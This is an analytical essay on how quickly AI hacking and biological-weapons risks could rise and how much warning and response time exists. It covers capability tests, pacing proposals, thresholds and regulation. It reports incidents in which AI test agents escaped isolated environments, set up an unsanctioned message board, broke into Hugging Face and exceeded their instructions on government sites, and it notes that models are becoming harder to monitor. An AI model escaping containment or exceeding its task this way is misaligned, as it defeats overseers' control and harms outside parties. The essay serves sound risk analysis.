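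Defenders can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. If they notice one failed attempt in a hundred, and shut the attacker out for good the first time they do, the chance falls from 55% to about 7% when p is 70%, and from nearly 100% to 54% when p is 80%. Making a single step twice as hard does less. It lowers the chance from 55% to 33% when p is 70% but leaves it above 99% when p is 80%, so a defence may lose almost all its value within a year as p rises.

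Cost also matters because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's model was less skilled, but an attacker could make about seventy times as many attempts with it for the same money, which may make up for the difference.

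### Tests of hacking skill

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Two models that AISI tested in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

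AISI does not know whether those two models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and its test can hardly show which. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

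AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, GPT-5.5 would complete each one about 96% of the time and Mythos Preview about 98%. So a difference of two percentage points per step may be enough to double the number of completed attacks.

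These simulations leave out much of what protects a real company. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Even a 1% chance of detection made a large difference in the repeated-attempts calculation, so the results show what AI can do to a badly defended network, but not how it would fare against a good security team.

Tests at the laboratories also suggest that AI's hacking skill rose sharply in the spring. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at turning software flaws into working attacks, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the report, but showed no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. It is hard to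 tell from such results whether progress slowed after the spring, because some hacking tests have become too easy to measure further gains.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained the attack, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

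OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gave a fuller account. The company had been testing how well several models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's systems, and set up an improvised message board. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them.

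Because the agents shared a message board, their attempts were far from independent. An agent that found something useful could pass it on, and others could continue from there instead of starting again. The agents also began to divide up the work. OpenAI concluded that sharing made them much more capable than any one agent alone. A test of agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate what a group can do.

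The agents did limited harm. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also used a small number of accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores, because many of them already had an answer that the test would have accepted.

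People disagreed about whether OpenAI had lost control of its AI. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, who thought the incident should make people take loss of control seriously. He said that nobody was directing the agents or had intended the attack, and that it did real harm. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, strongly suspected that the controls in OpenAI's testing laboratory had failed in a more ordinary way. He dismissed the company's claim that the tests had been "highly isolated" as an excuse or marketing.

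OpenAI's August account gives some support to both. The company admitted that it had not been running its monitors on these tests and that the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is the kind of failure Williams suspected. But OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

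The disagreement is partly about what "losing control" means. OpenAI lost control of its agents for more than a week if the phrase means that AI systems do serious damage that nobody asked for and nobody is stopping. It did not lose control in the sense of being unable to get it back, because it began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening. The incident is good evidence that the first kind of loss can happen at a leading company, but weak evidence about the second, which is the kind that could lead to a takeover. Carelessness at OpenAI is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents, found when the company went back over its own tests, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems.

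A related dispute concerned OpenAI's safety policy, which defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached this level until it had specified good enough safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several experts thought the models had met the definition. A model can meet it by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with only a general goal and no human help, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many such targets.

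Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the phrase about severity was open to argument. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about it, though in August it wrote that its Astra models "may have" critical hacking abilities. A threshold is of limited use if people can still dispute whether a model has crossed it after the model has broken into another company.

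### Novices in a laboratory

Nobody can safely measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured something close to it. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

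The participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but that difference was just within what chance could explain. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

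The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virus-makers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that one or two more could change the result. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to finish, about seven people in the AI group would have been expected to finish instead of five, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

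The participants' partial progress is more relevant to the threshold argument. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step but one. Help with many steps made little difference to the final result because most people still got stuck on something else. For instance, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

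This result could mean that AI is still below a threshold, where each improvement is wasted because the next step is still too hard. It could also mean that AI will never get beginners past the hardest steps, so the trial can't show how near the threshold is.

The models are also old. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the trial's last few weeks. People have had more practice with AI since then, and some newer tools specialise in biology. In other ways, the trial made the work too easy, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

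### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's judgements are more recent, though the company is judging its own products. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the lower one as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher one if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

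By June 2026 Anthropic treated its best model as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5.5, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold.

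Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision and quotes some of the evidence for it. Anthropic asked people to use the model on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. On a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to exaggerate how original its ideas were and was a poor judge of which technical details mattered.

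One measure of the model's usefulness had therefore nearly doubled in about seven weeks, while the plans remained impractical. Good judgement could be what the model still lacks. If so, the time saved is a poor measure of the danger now, but the danger could rise quickly once a model's judgement improves. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not specified what result would put a model over the threshold, and he doubts that the company's tests would detect a sudden change in advance.

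That doubt is reasonable. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision depended mostly on exercises run by people, in which models failed to show strategic judgement or expert-quality ideas. Such exercises are probably better than multiple-choice tests, but they involve few participants. Self-reports are also unreliable, as METR's first trial with software developers showed.

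The trial and Anthropic's lower threshold seem to conflict, since Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices and Anthropic assumes that its models could meaningfully help people without much training. But the models are about a year apart, and someone with a basic technical background may know more than most of the participants did. Anthropic is also being cautious, because unnecessary safeguards do fairly little harm, whereas leaving out necessary ones could kill a great many people. Repeating the trial with current models would be the obvious way to settle the question.

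### Why the two dangers would rise differently

Hacking suits repeated attempts very well because an attacker can run many copies of an AI at once and usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. An attempt at making a biological weapon might take months, and it requires materials, equipment and skilled hands. In the 20-step task, an attacker who gets each step right 70% of the time has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A group that could make only ten attempts would need to get each step right about 88% of the time to have the same chance. All else being equal, AI should therefore make hacking dangerous well before it makes biology dangerous.

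The number of attempts also depends on how many people are trying. A hundred groups making ten attempts each make 1,000 attempts, so wider access to a capable model could have the same effect as a large gain in skill. Few people want to cause an epidemic, which keeps the number of attempts low, but a single success could do far more damage than almost any computer attack.

For hacking, "fast" mostly means steep growth along a trend, perhaps with a small jump in the spring of 2026. The harm would not all begin at a single threshold, because attackers vary in skill and targets vary in how well they are defended. A more capable AI would first break into neglected systems and then into better-defended ones, so the damage should rise steeply, but with smaller incidents before the larger ones.

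The threshold effect fits biological weapons better. Models could improve at one step after another for years without any AI-assisted attacks, and then a catastrophe could occur. The danger could also seem to arrive fast because people notice it late, since the groups most likely to succeed would not announce their progress.

### Whether defence gains as much as attack

The usual reply is that AI helps defenders as much as attackers. This is a strong argument in hacking, because a software maker can use AI to find a flaw and repair it for everyone. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best available AI can find 90 of them. If the maker uses that AI first and repairs all 90, a criminal with the same AI finds nothing, but a criminal who uses it first has 90 ways in. So even when the two sides have equal skill, the one that starts earlier has a great advantage.

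Defenders can start earlier if they get the best models first. AISI found that the best downloadable models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so trusted defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI does not know whether the gap will keep shrinking, or how soon downloadable models will match what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do in the spring.

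After someone finds a flaw, each affected website stays open to attack until its owner installs a repair. If ten million websites need the repair and 99% of their owners install it promptly, 100,000 sites are still exposed. An AI can search for those sites much faster than anyone can persuade their owners to act.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's AI agents helped detect and stop the break-in, but the company had to rely on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models kept refusing its requests. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Kahn and Forlini that "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one". He wants defenders to have open models without restrictions. But attackers would have them too, and nobody can withdraw a downloadable model once it has been released. Robert Trager of Oxford University expects governments to restrict such models, but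 argues that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

Giving verified defenders the least restricted models seems a better compromise, and the companies have begun to do this. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the break-in. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement: everyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos. Such programmes help large companies with security teams more than they help a school with one overworked technician.

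The argument is weaker for biology. A software maker can send a fix around the world in an afternoon, but nobody can fix the human body that way. A new vaccine has to be tested, a step an attacker can skip, and then manufactured and distributed. AI may speed up the vaccine's design without doing much to speed up these later steps.

Defenders against biological weapons have one advantage because the attacker must get through every step. In the 20-step example, at 80% per step and with 1,000 attempts, making one step a thousand times less likely to succeed lowers the attacker's overall chance of success from nearly 100% to about 1%. Strict control over a material that the attacker can't do without might have a similar effect, however clever the AI becomes. This protection lasts only until the attacker finds a way round that step, and OpenAI's agents were good at finding ways round obstacles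 in July.

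## Whether there would be warning and time to respond

A defence against AI helps only if people put it in place before the harm happens, so the time they need to respond matters as well as the speed at which AI improves. A village below a dam is fairly safe if an alarm gives people two hours to leave and leaving takes one, but not if the only bridge is closed and leaving takes three.

### Warning time and response time

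Warning time is the time between the first sign of a danger and serious harm. Response time is how long people need to notice the sign, agree on what it means, decide what to do and do it. For policy, a danger is fast when response time is longer than warning time. A danger that builds up over five years is fast if it takes seven years to replace the old hospital computers it threatens. One that builds up within a month may be manageable if a company can switch off the model in an afternoon.

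When ability grows by doubling, a simple formula gives the warning time:

warning time = doubling time × number of doublings between the first sign and the dangerous level

If testers first notice a harmful skill at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain. If ability doubles every four months, that leaves a year to respond. If each doubling takes only 81% as long as the last, as in the earlier example of AI that improves AI, it leaves about ten months. If testers notice nothing until the skill is at half the dangerous level, only four months remain, and testers who check once a quarter could lose up to three of those months.

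Better detection can therefore gain as much time as slower progress. But the formula requires people to know the dangerous level, which they often don't. It also assumes growth without jumps. A large enough jump would take a model from below the level where the first sign appears to above the dangerous level, leaving no warning.

### Signs that could come too late

A test gives useful warning only while models get some but not all of it right. Models have moved beyond that range on several of the best tests, including the hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A harder new test may be just as uninformative at first because models score near zero, and they may then pass through the useful range quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best standard score rose from 1.5% to 62.7% in about four months.

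Outsiders also see the strongest models late, if at all. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. This is sensible protection against misuse, but it widens the gap between the models that exist and those the public can examine. If ability doubles every four months and outsiders see each model three months late, the best private model is about 68% more capable than the best one outsiders have seen (2^(3/4) = 1.68).

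Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would report incidents. Anthropic has begun to do this, and Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside testers the same access as its staff, according to Stanciuc. This should give earlier warning, but the public still depends on what the company lets the evaluators publish. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report.

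A test just before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A model can also do most of its work speeding up the company's own research before any customer uses it. Tests therefore have to begin during training and continue while staff use the model, which gives testers less time for each version.

Some incidents came to light only months later. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The harm was slight, but a count of incidents made in August would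 have been too low.

Companies may also find it harder to notice misbehaviour in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

### The record of forecasts

Good forecasts could make up for late warning signs by letting people prepare for a danger before any signs appear. Forecasts so far have a mixed record, with both overestimates and underestimates.

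Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than Christiano or Yudkowsky thought likely, and it solved the Navier–Stokes problem soon after Narayanan doubted that language models were close to great scientific insights. Cotra titled a 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

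Forecasts about AI's effect on work have more often predicted change too soon, as Hinton's did about radiologists. Some forecasts of AI's abilities for 2025 also overestimated the pace of progress, including Greenblatt's expectations for time horizons and the *AI 2027* scenario.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, later made the opposite mistake. Its August 2026 simulations gave very little chance of the research speed-up that it inferred from METR's report in November. Always moving its forecasts later, or always earlier, would therefore not correct them.

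Most of the well-known forecast revisions in 2026 moved dates earlier, including those by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Altman and Christiano also came to expect faster progress.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters read the same reports and one another's work. But a run of revisions in one direction is some reason to doubt the earlier forecasts. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it today, so a good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go in either direction. Either 2026 brought a lot of new information or forecasters had been slow to react to what they already knew, and probably both are true.

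The size of a revision matters more for policy than its direction. Sentinel's revision cut the time available by about three years. A government that had started a four-year programme to protect its computer systems, expecting to finish with a year to spare, would now expect to finish two years late. Forecasts this unstable still justify preparation, but scheduling it to end just before the predicted date would be rash.

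### What people did after July 2026

The months after the Hugging Face break-in show how quickly people respond to a fairly small incident. The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The last column assumes that AI ability doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Response | Time after the announcement | Growth in ability by then |
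|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies publish a letter on pacing AI | 1 week | 4% |
| OpenAI publishes its plan for pacing development | 4 weeks | 17% |
| Companies sign an accord at the White House | 10 weeks | 49% |
| Deadline for those companies to hire outside auditors | 23 weeks | 150% |
| Deadline for minimum standards of internal control | 28 weeks | 200% |

More than 1,100 employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's post *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters that the letter was "very important" and that OpenAI had helped with its wording. He preferred the word "pace" to "deceleration".

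OpenAI halted some of its training in July. It explained in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it was strengthening its monitoring and the security of its research environments. Despite these improvements, agents again got out of a supposedly secure test environment in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI paused training within a week and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

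OpenAI deserves some credit for how quickly the second pause came. But although the company had repaired its defences in response to the July incident, they were not good enough to contain the next agents. This is a general weakness of learning from incidents, because people tend to fix what went wrong last time while the models they are trying to contain keep improving.

AISI had a similar experience when agents in one of its own hacking tests took action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute reported this in August and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. So an expert organisation that controlled its own systems and had help from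 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre needed between one and two months to respond.

Governments have a harder task, because they must first agree among themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The American response in 2026 was faster than this comparison suggests. Within weeks of the break-in, members of Congress from both parties had introduced two bills, and the White House had sent three companies a draft framework for testing frontier models.

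The White House accord followed on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. This is quick for a government, but the commitments are voluntary, and auditors hired at the end of December will need time to learn how the companies work.

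President Trump, who signed the accord with the companies, had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that Trump thought the fears were overblown and wanted to keep the country's lead over China. Trump had also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, which a government can do without slowing development. But a president who rejects a slowdown is unlikely to force one on companies that miss a deadline.

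Since 2 August, the European Commission has had stronger legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts tests like those in which the models escaped outside the law. If so, the Commission has less power over those models than over released ones.

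Small incidents prompt action, at least when they are embarrassing and easy to understand. Whether that action comes in time depends on how soon serious harm would follow. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the danger could begin as early as March 2027. By then companies would have had a few months to use their auditors. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain.

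### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how far AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The limit on self-improvement is the most specific of these.

Amodei distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot yet improve itself in this full sense, but he thinks it may be able to soon. There is no obvious place to draw a line between the two. He proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.

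Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on laboratories to keep up with rivals. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 41% in 60 and 67% in 90. But waiting to use a new model does not hold back all of that growth, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In a 14-day wait, the laboratory does 21 days' worth of unassisted work instead of 28. With the new model, it can then make up the missing 7 days' worth in 3.5 days, so the wait delays progress by only that long.

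| Length of wait | Growth in ability over that time | Delay if the new model raises research speed from 1.5 to 2 times | Delay if it raises it from 2 to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 3.5 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 41% | 15 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 67% | 22.5 days | 72 days |

The last column shows an advantage of the proposal, which is that a wait slows development only a little when a new model is slightly more useful than the old one, and much more when the new model would cause a sudden acceleration. The wait also gives testers time with the finished model before it starts building its successor. But two weeks is very little time for testing, and AISI needed longer to make its own tests secure.

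Besides adopting the wait, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

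The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed by the 14-day waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring AI that nobody can stop. Six waits would then give humanity 84 extra days, on his generous assumption that no progress happens during them. With the milder speed-up in the table, the waits would give only 21 extra days.

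He had earlier compared the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion, because a driver is safe at any speed that allows the car to stop within the distance the driver can see. Slowing down is pointless only if the driver can see almost nothing or slows down too little. The state of the tests suggests that developers can see some way ahead, but not very far, and that 14 days is too little. The case for a complete stop depends on how likely the edge is to be closer than they can see.

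Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. The usual answer is that if Anthropic stopped alone and the next company was three months behind, that company would reach the same point three months later, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. There is some basis for this worry, since Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's essay appeared. But a company that stopped would also give a very strong warning, which might persuade a government to stop the others, though nobody knows how likely that is. The argument about rivals would be more convincing if the companies making it were already doing everything they could without weakening their position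 much, and it is hard to believe that 14 days is the longest wait Anthropic could manage.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that the companies being regulated would shape the rules to their own advantage. In September he had told the laboratories to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to a system of official approval.

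Anthropic replies that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models. A small firm with an ordinary model would not face the 60-day wait, so the rules would be a poor way to keep it out of the market. This reply does not answer a subtler charge, that rules can also protect the leading companies from each other. If they all slow down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead and spends less on competing.

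Critics who want more regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Their conclusion seems better than Sacks's. If companies have too much influence over a rule, someone else should write it, because leaving safety to those companies gives them even more influence.

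Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary harms, such as fraud or data leaks, but it works badly for catastrophes. If an accident does $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, the victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the company has too little reason to prevent the rest. Liability can still encourage a company to be careful in advance, but courts order compensation only after the harm, which would be too late to prevent an AI takeover.

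Sacks is right that the companies can slow down without a law, and Anthropic's example shows roughly how far they are willing to go. Anthropic waits 14 days, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks 60 to 90 would be appropriate. Competition explains the gap at least as well as insincerity on Amodei's part, and competition is the usual reason for making a rule that applies to everyone.

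### What each view recommends

Releasing AI models gradually is meant to reveal problems while they are small and to give schools, firms and regulators time to adapt before the next model arrives. This works if each model is a small improvement and society finishes adapting between releases. If a new model came out every four months, a hospital that needed a year to adapt would always be three models behind. That would hardly matter if each model were 5% better than the last, but if each were twice as good, the hospital would be protecting itself against models an eighth as capable as the newest one.

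Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, which has a great advantage over the other responses: it needs no forecast. A hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whether the attack comes in 2027 or 2037, and whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The work is slow, but it can begin before there is any sign of danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for haste because there is now a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may help defenders more than attackers. Over 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Signing the letter is easy, but the benefit depends on years of repair work afterwards. Resilience helps much less against an epidemic that spreads before there is a vaccine, or against AI that has already taken control of the systems people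 would use to recover.

Preset capability thresholds suit the view that progress will be fast but continuous. A company decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches a given level, so it can respond faster than if it had to start the debate from scratch. This works only if progress is smooth enough for testers to see the threshold coming. OpenAI's experience with Astra is a fairly encouraging example. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development (Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* covers the announcement). Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

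An earlier case is less encouraging. In February, experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the lower, "high" level of hacking risk. OpenAI answered, Nolan reports, that the policy required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not been shown to do so. Five months later, OpenAI's models reportedly worked independently for days while they attacked Hugging Face. The disputed safeguards might not have prevented the attack, since they were meant for models in wide use inside the company. But people had five months' warning and spent the time arguing about the wording of a policy. Thresholds would work better if someone other than the company decided whether a model had crossed them. By late November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI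 that dramatically speeds up research, and again the company itself chose how to respond.

Anyone who expects a sudden jump has little reason to trust any of these. If there may be no warning, people have to respond before the first clear sign, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. Christiano expects continuous progress but also wants a pause. Either view can lead to the same policy if growth is steep enough.

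Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because delay also harms people. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models show deception and other misbehaviour, so he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down now instead of earlier. But it is also worrying if the sudden-jump view is right, because researchers would have only a short time to study useful models before they became too dangerous to study.

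A halt could take years to put in place, because governments would have to agree on it, find the large data centres and check that nobody was cheating. Preparing for one is therefore useful even to people who hope it never happens, and the employees' letter asked for roughly this. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the two bills introduced in the summer, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or customers' access to it, in a crisis. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out that its coverage depends on past revenue, so a new model would not be covered on its first day, when nobody yet knows what it can do. The bill also exempts models that anyone can download, because no company can switch those off.
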